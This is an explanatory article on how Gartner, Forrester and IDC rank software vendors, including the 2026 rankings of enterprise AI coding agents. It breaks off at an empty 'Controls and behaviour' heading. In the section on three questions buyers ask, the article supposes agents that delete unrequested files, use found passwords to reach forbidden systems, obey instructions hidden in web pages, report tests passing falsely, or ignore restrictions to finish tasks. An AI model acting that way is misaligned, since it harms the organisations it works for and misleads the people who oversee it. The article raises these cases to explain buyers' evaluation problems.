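# Industry analyst rankings and which AI agents enterprises trust

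## What industry analysts do and why software buyers use them

Industry analyst firms sell research and advice on technology markets, both to organisations that buy software and to the vendors that make and sell it. Gartner, Forrester and IDC are the three largest, and each publishes charts that rank the vendors in a market against one another. Large organisations consult these charts when they decide what to buy. Since 2025 the firms have also ranked vendors of AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools, under varying degrees of human supervision.

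Suppose a bank with two thousand programmers wants an agent that can write and repair code. Its purchasing team might look up the Magic Quadrant for Enterprise AI Coding Agents, a chart of twelve vendors that Gartner published on 20 May 2026. Four of them, Anthropic, Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI, are in the quadrant Gartner labels Leaders, according to Virtualization Review's *AI Firms Push Cloud Giants from 'Leaders' Quadrant in Gartner AI Coding* (2026). Anyone can get the report behind the chart without a Gartner subscription by filling in the form on OpenAI's *Download the Gartner Magic Quadrant* page.

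Gartner asks readers not to rely too heavily on its Magic Quadrant chart. In the notice that accompanies the report, it states that it does not endorse any vendor or advise buyers to choose only among the top-rated ones. *How Markets and Vendors Are Evaluated in Gartner Magic Quadrants* (Flewelling, Weaver and Black, 2024) recommends using the chart to narrow a list of candidates and warns against deciding on it alone. A bank that took this advice would still have plenty of work to do, but it could bring a list of four vendors to a meeting instead of twelve, which would be much easier to discuss.

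### The buyer's problem

Even an organisation with two thousand programmers may need outside help to choose a programming tool. *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, Pollock and Williams's study of Gartner, gives several reasons why buyers find it hard to choose large software systems. One is that nobody can learn much about such a system by looking at it. Pollock and Williams call these systems "informational products", the economist Oliver Williamson's term for goods whose properties become clear only once an organisation has installed and used them. Another reason is that a company may spend millions on a system and then not buy another of the kind for years, so its staff get little practice at buying.

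The buyer also has to predict whether the vendor will survive, and whether it will keep investing in this product or move to another market. The vendor knows far more about these things than the buyer does, and it has a reason not to be fully honest. Pollock and Williams argue that buyers in this position fall back on reputation, as an indirect sign of what a vendor can do and a check on its temptation to cheat.

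Buyers used to learn about a vendor's reputation by asking people they knew at other companies. As products multiplied and changed faster, this became less adequate, and analyst firms took over part of the job. They collect the experiences of a vendor's customers, combine them with what the vendor submits, and sell the resulting assessments. Pollock and Williams call this material "community knowledge" and point out how profitable the trade is, since customers share their experiences for free and buyers pay for the assessments.

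Not all of this applies fully to coding agents. A bank can let a few teams try three or four agents for a month, a much fuller test than it could give an accounting system that takes two years to install. A trial reveals something about quality, but it is poor evidence of what will happen in the third year of a contract, where the older problem remains in full. Gartner's analysts found that vendors are moving from a fixed price per user towards charges based on how much work the agents do, so the bank's bill may end up quite different from the one it first agreed to. The same analysts expect vendors that expand from writing code into reviewing and testing it to become harder to leave. On the day it published the ranking, Gartner (2026) said that commercial maturity and "market durability" matter alongside product quality, "especially for medium- to long-term commitments".

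When the bank pays for advice, it still has to judge the adviser. Medicine and law deal with this problem through examinations, entry requirements and codes of conduct. Industry analysts have not followed that model, according to Williams and Pollock (2015) in *Industry Analysts*. A big firm's brand serves the same purpose as a doctor's professional qualification. Williams and Pollock add that a firm that ranks vendors also needs formal methods and internal review, so that it can defend its judgements and show that it reached them independently.

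### Three firms and their charts

Gartner is by far the largest of the three. It sells subscriptions to its research, which include access to its analysts, and it runs conferences and a consulting business. Gartner's *2025 Annual Report* reports more than 13,000 client enterprises and more than 500,000 direct conversations with them in the year. A chief information officer, the executive in charge of a company's computing, might use the subscription to choose AI tools or decide how to govern them. Vendors also buy advice on which products to back, how to bring them to market and how to price them. They accounted for a little under a quarter of Gartner's contract value, according to its report for 2024.

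In Forrester's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), George Colony, who runs the company, explains what it does. A client company signs a contract that gives a set number of its executives access to the research. They bring their three to five main projects, read what Forrester has published on them, and book calls of 30 or 50 minutes with its analysts, who held more than 31,000 such sessions in 2025. Forrester also runs events and does consulting. The consulting has included content marketing, which is material that a client commissions to promote its own business. Forrester plans to keep producing custom content for clients but stop offering strategy consulting.

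IDC originally focused on vendors. It was founded in 1964, and its best-known products are forecasts and regular counts of how much each vendor sells, according to Everything-PR's *IDC* (2026), a profile on a public relations trade site. The investment firm Blackstone has owned it since 2021. IDC has more than 1,000 analysts and credits its research chief with widening its work from a "vendor-focused model" to one that serves buyers equally.

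All three firms have both software buyers and vendors as customers, so a vendor on one of their charts may also be a client of the firm that made it.

Analyst firms' charts look similar but plot different things. Gartner's Magic Quadrant plots vendors by Ability to Execute on the vertical axis and Completeness of Vision on the horizontal axis. Vendors high on both are Leaders, those strong mainly on execution are Challengers, those strong mainly on vision are Visionaries, and the rest are Niche Players.

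To produce a Forrester Wave, an analyst chooses criteria for a market, scores each vendor on them and weights the scores. The totals place each vendor in one of three bands: Leader, Strong Performer or Contender. Vendors with better customer feedback get a more prominent marker. Clients can adjust the findings to their own needs, which helps buyers with unusual priorities. Forrester says the Wave rests on its "analysis and opinion". The firm maintains hundreds of these evaluations, covering thousands of vendors.

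The IDC MarketScape also has two axes, Capabilities and Strategies, and sorts vendors into Leaders, Major Players, Contenders and Participants. IDC draws each vendor as a bubble sized by its market share, so readers can see which vendors are large regardless of their scores. IDC advertises the MarketScape to buyers as a way to find vendors that fit their needs and to confirm investment decisions. On the same page, it tells vendors that the chart will "support your marketing messages through unbiased, third-party content".

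Vision and strategy count for a lot in these charts. That makes sense, because a vendor's plans are the hardest part for a buyer to check alone. They are also the part that depends most on the analyst's judgement.

### How the Magic Quadrant began

The best-known of the three charts started as a rough sketch. Duncan Chapple, a specialist in analyst relations (managing a vendor's dealings with analyst firms), describes its origins in Influencer Relations' *Is this how the Quadrant lost its Magic?*. Gideon Gartner, who founded the firm in 1979, liked what he called stalking horses, which were tables or diagrams that presented an imprecise idea for other people to criticise and improve. Similar charts appeared in the firm's research during the 1980s. One early chart Chapple describes was an analyst's guess about where a market was heading.

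Clients who could not get through the written research liked the charts, and Gartner needed something that sold. The advertising company Saatchi and Saatchi had bought the firm for $90 million in 1988 and sold it two years later for $63.4 million. Manny Fernandez became chief executive in 1991, coming from Dataquest, a research firm that focused on numerical data, and the charts became much more common under him. Gartner first used the name Magic Quadrant in public in 1994. It was hiring quickly at the time, especially outside the United States, and people who worked there told Chapple that the format let new analysts produce persuasive research before they had fully learned their markets.

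The Magic Quadrant at first showed where an analyst thought a market would go, but it came to show the market as it stood. After several revisions, the most drastic in 2005, it also involved the heavy data-gathering that vendors now face. Chapple describes this as a move from connoisseurial review, which gives an expert's judgement, as a wine critic does, towards procedural review, which reports the outcome of a comparative test. He takes the distinction from the sociologist Grant Blank. He thinks the Magic Quadrant has become somewhat more procedural but still rests on "the quantification of opinions which are highly qualitative". He says his conversations with former staff were not exhaustive, so his account of the 1990s is best read as a plausible reconstruction.

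### What researchers know about the analysts' influence

Christopher May, a political economist who sat on several computing projects at Lancaster University, wrote in a book review for LSE's business blog that he took a while to realise that the "Gartner" people kept citing in meetings was an analyst firm, not a colleague. Buyers, sellers and journalists treat analysts as powerful, but their influence is hard to measure and there is little research behind that belief.

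Bernard and Gallupe (2013), in *IT Industry Analysts*, a review of the academic literature, wrote that Gartner, Forrester and IDC "are reputed to have a major impact" on how organisations acquire and use technology, and proposed research into what that impact had been. Two years later, Williams and Pollock still called the field under-researched. Pollock and Williams published the first book-length study, *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, in 2016. As late as 2022, Pollock, Williams and D'Adderio wrote in *Figuring out IT markets* that researchers had paid little attention to how analysts create and abandon the market categories in which they rank vendors. The paper found that the firms promote categories that clients find useful and adjust or drop those that no longer attract notice.

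Much of this work comes from one group in Edinburgh that relies on close observation. For the 2015 article, the researchers spent more than 100 hours watching analysts deal with vendors and buyers at conferences, and interviewed more than 20 analysts, as well as vendors and clients. Krzysztof Klincewicz instead analysed the text of Gartner's reports. He concluded that analysts act as agenda-setters, as oracles whose predictions are vague enough to survive failure, and as judges, according to the University of Warsaw's *Gartner and other truth-tellers*. Such studies show how analysts work and how people talk about them, but they cannot show how many purchases would have gone to a different vendor without the chart. The Edinburgh observation also ended well before anyone ranked an AI agent.

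The buyers Pollock and Williams studied in the Edinburgh research were wary of the Magic Quadrant. They joked that it might be flawed but used it anyway, which rules out the explanation that buyers are simply taken in.

### Three questions about an AI agent

Until 2026 Gartner's ranking in this area covered "AI code assistants". An assistant suggests or completes code and answers questions in a chat window, and a programmer decides what to do with each suggestion. A coding agent takes a goal, plans the work, changes the code, runs the tests, diagnoses any failures and tries again until the result meets the given criteria. It needs access to the company's code, its command line and often its cloud services. Gartner's analysts note that agents work through many steps with less human oversight than assistants, which can magnify the weaknesses of an organisation's controls as well as its strengths.

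This adds to what a buyer needs to know. A rating of a coding agent could answer any of three questions, and the answers can differ more easily than one might expect.

**Is the vendor commercially sound?** The bank wants to know whether the company will still exist in five years, respond to support requests, and offer a contract that the bank's lawyers can accept. To judge this, it can look at the vendor's financial accounts, support arrangements and record with large customers.

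**Does the product work?** The bank wants code that is correct and saves its programmers time. It can find out whether the product provides this from benchmarks, a trial on its own code, or other customers.

**Does the agent behave safely?** While doing a task, an agent might delete files that nobody asked it to touch, or use a password it came across to reach a system it isn't supposed to access. It might also obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or report that tests passed when they did not.

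A vendor's wealth and reliability don't guarantee a good agent, and a start-up with three months of cash can have the best one on the market. An agent may also finish nearly every task partly because it ignores restrictions that would have stopped a more careful one, so the same behavior raises its performance score and worsens its safety record.

Analysts rely a good deal on the experience of existing customers, which helps them judge the vendor and the product but is a poor guide to safety, because serious failures can be too rare for most customers to have seen. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in every 10,000 tasks. A customer who has given it 500 tasks has about a 95 per cent chance of never having seen this happen, and will recommend the agent in good faith. If the bank then gives it 100,000 tasks a year, it should expect around ten such incidents. To find the fault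 before the purchase, somebody has to run the agent many times in situations that tempt or trick it into misbehaving.

Gartner considers safety to some extent. According to Virtualization Review, a product could qualify for the 2026 chart only if it let people review and approve the agent's changes and kept detailed logs of its actions. These features help a bank catch an agent that misbehaves, but the bank can't tell from them how often that will happen.

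## How a vendor gets its position in a ranking

Before Gartner places vendors on a Magic Quadrant, it decides whether the market should have one. According to Gartner's *FAQ* on the charts, the firm picks established, distinct markets where comparing vendors would be useful to its clients. Very new or very mature markets may instead get a Market Guide, which describes vendors without placing them on a chart.

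Gartner's definition of the market also determines which products count as rivals. Spotlight's *Magic Quadrant for Enterprise AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of Gartner's coding-agent report, lists several kinds of product that Gartner left out of the chart, including tools that mainly review code and tools that build applications from written requests for people who don't write code. IIAR's *Gartner Magic Quadrant shortcomings*, a critique from a professional association for analyst relations staff, calls the choice of which features to count "extremely subjective".

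### Getting onto the chart

A vendor in the market must meet the inclusion criteria, many of which set a minimum size. Gartner's January 2026 Magic Quadrant for source-to-pay suites, which large companies use to find suppliers, place orders and pay invoices, lists its thresholds, evidence and weights. A vendor needed at least 40 customers with revenues or budgets of $500 million or more that were already using the required modules. It also had to have signed 12 more customers of that size in 2024 and sold the suite to at least four customers outside its home region in the past year. Raindrop, a six-year-old vendor, offered a full suite but had too few customers using all of it, so it received an honourable mention instead of a place on the chart.

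According to Spotlight, a vendor of coding agents needed 500 paying customers or $25 million in revenue to be included. It also needed ten customers in three or more regions, 15 per cent of its revenue from outside its home market, and a set of mandatory features. These thresholds make some sense for a bank with offices in a dozen countries, since a supplier that has worked in only one may struggle to support the others. They also exclude a young company that has an excellent agent but has sold it only at home. Gartner accepts that a vendor it leaves out may still be viable and competitive, but someone who looks only at the chart will not see it.

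Gartner also considers its clients' interest in a vendor, which it measures using their inquiries and other data. Influencer Relations' *Locked Out of the Magic Quadrant?*, which advises vendors, describes an indicator that rewards breadth, so that 100 customer reviews from many industries and regions can count for more than 500 from one industry in one region.

A vendor cannot ask to be on the chart or left off it. Gartner (2025) explains that its analysts include every vendor that meets the criteria, whether or not the vendor cooperates, because clients want to see the whole market. This rule is sensible because if vendors could withdraw after seeing a bad result, the charts would show only those that were happy with their positions.

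### What the analysts look at

Before the research begins, vendors under consideration receive the market definition and the inclusion criteria, which Gartner (2025) says it sends to everyone at the same time. The vendors then fill in a questionnaire, brief the analysts and demonstrate the product. For source-to-pay suites, the demonstrations were on video.

In 2012 Michael Rasmussen, a specialist in governance and compliance software, complained that Gartner gave vendors a script and a short slot for their demonstrations (The Register, 2012). A vendor could not show an unusual strength that was not in the script. But if each vendor chose what to show, the analysts would see each product at its best and find the products hard to compare.

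The analysts also gather evidence from customers. In 2017 Gartner asked vendors for five to seven customer references for each Magic Quadrant, according to IIAR (2017). For the 2026 source-to-pay report, Gartner drew on conversations with hundreds of its clients and on verified reviews from Peer Insights, its site for user reviews. These sources are better in one respect, because a vendor asked for references will suggest customers who like it. For financial data, Gartner used a commercial database for public companies and the vendors' own figures for private ones.

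The list of evidence for the source-to-pay ranking includes no tests that Gartner ran itself. Amrit Williams, a former Gartner analyst, wrote in 2009 that the firm had no testing facility, according to Seebacher's *How Vendors Learn to Play the Gartner Game*. The cost of installing a dozen purchasing systems may explain the lack of testing, but it would be a weaker excuse for relying on demonstrations of coding agents.

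### Fifteen criteria

The analysts then score each vendor on up to 15 criteria, seven for Ability to Execute and eight for Completeness of Vision. Gartner uses the same 15 in every market but weights them differently. The table gives the weights for source-to-pay suites.

| Axis | Criterion | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | Product or service | Current features and quality | High |
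| Execute | Overall viability | Finances, and the chance that the vendor keeps investing in the product | Medium |
| Execute | Sales execution and pricing | Presales work, negotiation, prices | Medium |
| Execute | Market responsiveness and record | Reactions to rivals and to changes in demand | Not rated |
| Execute | Marketing execution | Promotion and brand awareness | Low |
| Execute | Customer experience | Technical support, user groups, service agreements | Medium |
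| Execute | Operations | Organisation, staff and systems | Medium |
| Vision | Market understanding | Grasp of what buyers want, and skill in turning it into products | Medium |
| Vision | Marketing strategy | Clear and consistent messages | Not rated |
| Vision | Sales strategy | Choice of sales channels and partners | Low |
| Vision | Offering (product) strategy | Plans for developing the product | High |
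| Vision | Business model | Soundness of the business proposition | Not rated |
| Vision | Vertical or industry strategy | Plans for particular industries | Low |
| Vision | Innovation | Use of money and expertise for investment or defence | High |
| Vision | Geographic strategy | Plans for other regions | Medium |

Only one of the 15 criteria, product or service, is about the product as it is today. Another, offering strategy, is about what the product will become. The other 13 concern the vendor's business, although a few touch on the product. For instance, customer experience includes technical support, and market understanding includes the ability to turn customers' wishes into products. Gartner defines innovation by how a vendor uses its resources, so it is also a business criterion.

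In *Most Software Buyers Misuse the Gartner Magic Quadrant*, Keith Andes, who used to co-write a Magic Quadrant and now works for a vendor, concludes that neither axis measures product quality. He compares the chart to a ranking of fast-food chains, in which McDonald's would be a Leader whether or not a particular diner liked the food. He is right about the general emphasis but overstates it. Gartner's definition of the product criterion includes quality, and in the source-to-pay report this criterion had the highest weight on its axis. Counting the criteria therefore understates the product's importance, by an amount that depends on the numerical weights behind "High" and "Medium", which Gartner does not publish.

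Gartner says it dropped three criteria because market responsiveness was closely correlated with operations and sales, and because marketing methods and business models were much the same across the market. These reasons are sensible, but being able to drop a fifth of the criteria shows how much discretion the analysts have.

### How the weights decide the order

In an invented example, an analyst scores two vendors, A and B, out of 5 on each of three criteria. A has the better product, but B has stronger finances and is better at selling.

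| | Product | Viability | Sales | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 4, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.92 |
| Vendor B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

With equal weights, B is well ahead. If product counts four times as much as each of the other two criteria, A's average is (4 × 4.5 + 2.5 + 3) ÷ 6, or 3.92, and A moves ahead of B even though neither vendor has changed.

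If product has weight *w* and the others have weight 1, A's weighted total is 4.5*w* + 5.5 and B's is 3.5*w* + 8.5. The totals are equal when *w* is 3, so B leads at lower values of *w* and A leads at higher ones.

The source-to-pay report gave product a High weight and gave viability and sales Medium weights. If High counts twice as much as Medium, B beats A by 3.88 to 3.63, but if it counts four times as much, A wins. So even a reader who knew all six scores and Gartner's labels could not tell which vendor should be higher.

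Real vendors differ on more criteria than this, and a vendor that is better on every criterion will rank first under any weights. The weights matter most when vendors have similar scores or opposite strengths, as a start-up with a very good agent and a large, established software company might.

A lawsuit made public how the weights changed in one ranking. NetScout, which sells network monitoring tools, sued Gartner over a 2014 Magic Quadrant that rated it a Challenger. NetScout alleged that Gartner favoured vendors that bought its consulting, but the courts found that NetScout had not produced the evidence to support this. The Connecticut Supreme Court's 2020 decision, *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.*, quotes the analysts' emails.

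On 2 December 2013 the lead analyst, Jonah Kowall, sent colleagues a draft with NetScout in the Leaders quadrant. Two days later a new draft put it exactly on the line between Leaders and Challengers. Kowall wrote that he still thought NetScout and another vendor should be Leaders, or at least on the line, and that they might be too low on Ability to Execute. The next day he sent a third draft and explained that he had "tweaked some of the weightings to give us better control". NetScout rose on Ability to Execute but fell on Completeness of Vision, which put it further into the Challengers quadrant.

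This is one report from more than a decade ago, and the court had to view the record in the light most favourable to NetScout. Changing the weights does not necessarily imply bad faith, since a formula may well be wrong if it gives a result that an experienced analyst finds absurd. But when an analyst adjusts the weights after seeing the positions, the scores are no longer an independent check on the analyst's opinion.

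At a Gartner conference in 2026, Gartner's Pia Orup Lund, whose team produces two Magic Quadrants, said that a Magic Quadrant "represents the Gartner opinion based on data". Influencer Relations' *Beyond the Dot* (2026), which reports her talk, takes this to mean that good evidence may not be enough for a vendor if the analyst already has a different view.

### Review before publication

Other Gartner analysts review the draft next. Gartner (2019) says the reviewers know the subject but did not work on the report, and that the result is a consensus rather than one person's view. In NetScout's case, several reviewers asked why it was a Challenger and not a Leader, and it stayed a Challenger. The court's account does not show how Gartner dealt with their questions.

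Vendors then have between four hours and one week to review and correct the draft, depending on its length, according to the Gartner ombuds office, which handles complaints. Orup Lund said that Gartner asks them to check for factual errors but not to check the analysis. A vendor that disagrees with its position can use a separate complaints process. Kart (2023), writing for Gartner, says this process is open to every vendor in a report, client or not. Gartner sometimes does a wider review. After the vendor Rubrik complained in 2019, Gartner had a new analyst review the scores of every vendor in the report.

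The difference between a fact and an analysis matters in practice. NetScout received its draft on 9 January 2014 and on 17 January sent a detailed argument that its score for vision was too low. Kowall replied that he needed NetScout to propose specific changes to the text before a final call that day. NetScout proposed none, the call did not take place, and Gartner published the report on 6 March with NetScout still a Challenger.

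After managers give final approval, Gartner publishes the chart with an "as of" date, and the chart does not reflect later events. Gartner usually updates each chart once a year. *Gartner's Magic Quadrant Evolution Demands Consistent, Orchestrated Influence* (Rockhold, 2026) reports that Gartner will try updating some charts twice a year and is cutting the number of questions it asks vendors.

Gartner also has a lighter format for new markets, the Emerging Market Quadrant, which Rockhold says it is extending to nine more markets in a pilot. Three of the nine are for AI agents or tools for building them. Vendors get fewer than ten questions and three weeks to answer, participation is optional, and Gartner may refresh the chart as often as every eight weeks. The analysts' own opinion counts for more than in a full Magic Quadrant. This seems reasonable in a fast-moving market, but the chart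 looks much like a Magic Quadrant and has less evidence behind it.

### How Forrester and IDC do it

Producing a Forrester Wave takes about 18 weeks. An analyst and a research director write the criteria, which Forrester wants to be "differentiating, rather than exhaustive", so a weakness that every vendor shares may not appear. The criteria fall into two groups, current offering and strategy, according to *How to Read the Forrester Wave for Text Analytics*, a guide for buyers from the vendor InMoment. Vendors have about four weeks to return a questionnaire and name reference customers, then two weeks to give a strategy briefing and a product demonstration. Forrester sometimes writes the demonstration scenarios.

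Forrester interviews or surveys the reference customers and may speak to others as well. It forbids vendors from discussing the answers with their references or asking them to change what they said. When Forrester decides how prominent to make a vendor's marker, it also considers whether the vendor supplied as many references as requested and how many of them replied, so a vendor could get a less prominent marker because satisfied customers didn't respond.

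For each criterion, the analyst writes a scale that explains what earns each score. Under Forrester's review policy, vendors that took part in full receive their scorecards and can dispute factual points. They cannot appeal the criteria, scales or weights, which Forrester regards as "a matter of opinion", or how it interpreted customer feedback. A vendor that does not cooperate still appears in the Wave, and Forrester may use estimates to score it. Such a vendor cannot comment on its scorecard, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate next time.

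IDC publishes less about its method. In its *Worldwide Agentic Contact Center–as-a-Service Platforms 2026 Vendor Assessment* (2026), which ranks AI agent platforms for customer service, the two axes are Capabilities and Strategies. Capabilities covers the product, sales and marketing, and business execution in the short term. Strategies covers how well a vendor's plans match what customers will need in three to five years. The detailed criteria vary by market. For document scanners, IDC included the product's functions under both headings, alongside items such as growth, the pace of research, delivery and customer service. As with the Magic Quadrant, much of the assessment concerns the vendor's business.

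IDC says that the lines between the four categories on its MarketScape move with the weighting of the two axes. A vendor could therefore become a Leader without any change in its scores if IDC gave more weight to strategy.

| | Gartner Magic Quadrant | Forrester Wave | IDC MarketScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Questionnaire, briefings, demonstrations, client conversations, user reviews, financial data | Questionnaire, strategy briefing, demonstration, reference customers | Qualitative and quantitative criteria; market-share data |
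| Hands-on testing by the firm | None listed as a step | None listed as a step; the vendor gives the demonstration | None in the method statement |
| Published scores | Position only; clients can get product scores in a companion report | Yes, for each criterion, in the report | Position and market share; no scores for each criterion on its public pages |
| Published weights | High, Medium, Low or Not rated | Yes, after publication | No figures on its public pages |
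| Right of reply | Factual check for all ranked vendors, then a complaints process | Scorecard review for vendors that take part in full; no appeal on weights | None described on its public pages |

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Gartner discloses a good deal more about its rankings than critics who call them opaque sometimes suggest. A free copy of a Magic Quadrant includes the market definition, the inclusion thresholds, the 15 criteria, the weight label for each criterion and often the reason for that weight. It also lists the types of evidence Gartner used and each vendor's strengths and cautions.

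Readers of a Gartner ranking cannot see a vendor's score on any criterion or the number behind each weight label. They also cannot see the questionnaires, the demonstrations, the reviewers' comments or the earlier drafts, so nobody outside Gartner can recalculate a vendor's position or find out whether the weights changed after the analysts first saw the positions. The IIAR calls the hidden weightings the "most contested flaw" in the method.

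Gartner's paying clients can change the weights on an interactive version of the chart and see it redrawn. This could reveal something about the hidden scores. If the tool allows it, a client who put nearly all the weight on viability would see roughly how the vendors compare on it. Ranked vendors see a draft of their own entry before publication, but Gartner (2025) forbids analysts to discuss specific scores with them.

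Forrester shows more of how it calculates its rankings. It says readers can look up a vendor's scores and the scales behind them. People who have not bought the report can also see some of the results, because Forrester lets vendors advertise the criteria on which they got the top score, though vendors are less likely to advertise the others. Even a client who can recalculate every total in a Wave has to take the scores on trust, because the questionnaires and customer interviews behind them are private. When a scale calls for judgement, another analyst might have given a 3 instead of a 5.

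IDC's free copies are less informative than Gartner's. When a vendor buys an excerpt from a MarketScape, IDC includes only that vendor's profile, so the reader can see that a competitor has a lower position but not why.

### Are there good reasons to withhold the scores?

Gartner says its analysts may not discuss scores with vendors because this ensures equal treatment and keeps its clients' conversations confidential. Equal treatment is a good reason not to tell one vendor its scores in private, but it doesn't justify withholding them from everyone, since publishing all the scores at once would also treat vendors equally. Forrester already does something close to this.

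Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because a low score could point to an unhappy customer if a vendor had only a few customers. But a score such as 2.5 for sales would reveal less about clients than the text Gartner already prints. In its source-to-pay report, Gartner writes that clients gave "fairly consistent testimony" that the vendor Zycus's product did well, but that its sales team raised concerns about signing a deal.

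Andes also says that the method is Gartner's confidential intellectual property. Because Gartner sells research, this would justify reserving the scores for paying clients, but it does not explain why clients cannot have them. Gartner already gives clients this kind of information in its Critical Capabilities reports, which compare products rather than vendors. Gartner's *FAQ* on those reports explains that analysts score each product from 1 to 5 on each capability and weight the scores for several typical uses. Clients can then change the weights. Gartner's *Content Compliance Policy* tells vendors not to quote from the tables of scores, so Gartner can share scores with clients while limiting how vendors use them in advertising.

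Gartner could also argue that publishing scores would make an opinion look like a measurement. This is a fair worry, because a score of 3.92 looks far more exact than any analyst's judgement of a vendor's business model. But the position of a dot already implies a number on each axis, and readers compare dots that are a few millimetres apart. Research Live's *ZL calls Gartner stance on libel suit 'misleading'* reports that ZL Technologies, a software company that sued Gartner over its place among the Niche Players, objected that companies with serious problems expect more than mere opinion from Gartner. Publishing the scores would let those companies see which parts of the opinion they agreed with.

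Publishing its weights would probably not make Gartner easier to sue, though it would still have to be careful about any facts it published. In the NetScout case, the Connecticut Supreme Court treated Gartner's criteria and weights as matters of opinion, which cannot be proved true or false. It cited an earlier ruling in the ZL case that a mathematical model does not turn opinions into facts. It also cited decisions that an opinion based on fully disclosed facts cannot support a defamation claim, while one that implies undisclosed facts sometimes can.

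Publishing the exact weights and scores would help a buyer choosing between A and B more than a vendor trying to game the ranking. The buyer could see whether the order of A and B depends on how much the product counts. The risk of gaming may be the best argument for withholding the numbers, since a vendor that knew pricing counted for 9 per cent and customer support for 4 could polish its answers on pricing and neglect support. But vendors can already see from Gartner's labels which criteria count most, so exact weights would add fairly little. At Forrester, according to InMoment, vendors learn the weights only after publication, which reduces the risk, though they could still use them to prepare for the next Wave.

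## What the 2026 rankings of AI agents measure

Gartner's Magic Quadrant for Enterprise AI Coding Agents applies the method to agents. Gartner defines coding agents as "autonomous or semiautonomous software engineering solutions". They produce source code and related material, such as tests and documentation, but not a running application. The market was worth roughly $9.8 billion to $11 billion a year in April 2026, according to Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum*.

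Gartner placed the twelve vendors as follows.

| Quadrant | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Leaders | Anthropic, Cursor, GitHub, OpenAI |
| Challengers | Alibaba Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cognition, Google |
| Visionaries | Tabnine |
| Niche Players | Atlassian, BytePlus, JetBrains |

GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, advertises that it came highest on Ability to Execute, and Cursor advertises that it came furthest on Completeness of Vision. Spotlight's *Top Vendor Products for Enterprise AI Coding Agents in 2026* describes Gartner's Leaders in this market as vendors that have distinctive products, innovate quickly, appeal to both developers and large companies, and have viable business models and "enterprise-grade governance, security and operational maturity". A bank worried about what an agent might do to its systems would care most about governance and security, so it needs to know what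 Gartner includes in each.

### What a product had to offer

Spotlight lists eight features that a product needed before Gartner would rank it.

| Mandatory feature | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Autonomous task execution | The agent works through many steps without continuous guidance |
| Iterative verification and self-correction | The agent tests its code and fixes what fails |
| Tool and environment integration | The agent connects to editors, command lines and build systems |
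| Advanced context awareness | The agent finds the relevant parts of a project by itself |
| Native Model Context Protocol support | The agent reaches outside tools and data through a common standard |
| Human oversight, traceability and auditability | People can approve changes and read detailed logs |
| Usage analytics | Managers can see what the agents do and what they get for the money |
| Enterprise controls and data protection | Managers control access and configure the agent; the vendor guarantees not to train its models on customers' code |

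Five of these features add to what the agent can do or reach. Oversight, analytics and enterprise controls let the buyer monitor or restrict the agent. A vendor can offer every feature on the list without showing how often its agent breaks a restriction.

Gartner also scores the products themselves in a companion report, *Critical Capabilities for Enterprise AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 15 capabilities and six typical uses for the same twelve vendors. Most of the capabilities are kinds of work, such as code review, code translation, and testing and debugging. Another, Agent Governance, appears from its name to cover permissions and policies. According to Video Highlight's *2026 Magic Quadrant for Enterprise AI Coding Agents*, the analysts discussed governance in a webinar on the ranking as a way to manage access levels and keep agents out of databases they should not access. That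 page is a machine-made summary that misspells several vendors' names, so its details may be unreliable.

If the summary is right, the companion report separates vendors that the chart groups together. Cursor scored highest for work in which a programmer stays in control and uses the agent as a helper. Anthropic scored highest for work in which an event, such as a failed build, triggers an agent that gathers what it needs and finishes the task alone. But the analysts also said that Anthropic faced challenges with enterprise readiness, meaning how well a vendor can serve large organisations. Anthropic's high score and the warning both matter to the bank, but the chart shows neither.

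### From code assistants to coding agents

The 2024 edition of Gartner's *Magic Quadrant for AI Code Assistants* listed features such as a chat window, command-line code completion, and dashboards showing how much suggested code programmers accepted. The 2025 edition also listed specialised agents that carry out complex tasks alone, and support for the Model Context Protocol. In 2026, Gartner required both in some form for inclusion in the ranking and renamed the market.

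The Leaders changed as well. According to Virtualization Review, AWS, GitHub and GitLab presented themselves as Leaders in both 2024 and 2025, as did Google in 2024 and Cognition in 2025. In 2026 AWS and Google were Challengers because, in Virtualization Review's view, computing infrastructure and a large base of developers are no longer enough to lead. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which used to supply AI models to other vendors' coding tools, now sell complete agents and compete with their own customers.

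This is probably right, but the change of definition cannot explain everything. Cognition, which specialises in AI, also fell from Leader to Challenger. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, was a Challenger under all three definitions. GitLab does not appear on the 2026 chart. Gartner left out coding agents that customers can get only as part of a broader developer platform, which might have excluded GitLab. A vendor could also have been excluded for missing a sales threshold or lacking a mandatory feature.

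Gartner changed its criteria while the vendors were changing their products, so the charts don't show how much each change affected the rankings. Separating the two effects would require scoring the 2026 products against the 2025 criteria. The quadrants do show that AWS and Google lost their places because of vision, the axis that depends most on the analysts' judgement. Both are now Challengers, a group that is strong on execution and weaker on vision. In the webinar, the analysts described the big cloud companies as having strong infrastructure but less distinctive products.

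Two months earlier, in March 2026, Gartner had taken a very different view of Google's vision. *AI Vendor Race* called Google "the company to beat" for enterprise agentic AI platforms, which companies use to build and run many kinds of agents, on the grounds that it "outpaces competition in vision and innovation". An earlier note in the same series had named OpenAI the company to beat among providers of large language models (Gartner, 2025).

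These judgements do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can have the best plan for a platform on which a bank builds its own agents for customer service, fraud checks and payroll, and an ordinary plan for an agent that writes code. Google also did well in related markets. Mitchell (2026), in *Google named Gartner conversational AI leader again*, reports that Google placed furthest on vision and highest on execution in the July ranking of conversational AI platforms. Haranas (2026), in *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner's Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026*, lists both AWS and Google among the Leaders in cloud AI infrastructure.

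A buyer could still make a mistake by treating any of these results as a rating of the company as a whole. Google's ranking depends on how Gartner defines the market, and a purchasing team that reads "Google is a Leader" in July may not notice that the July chart was about customer service.

### Controls and behaviour

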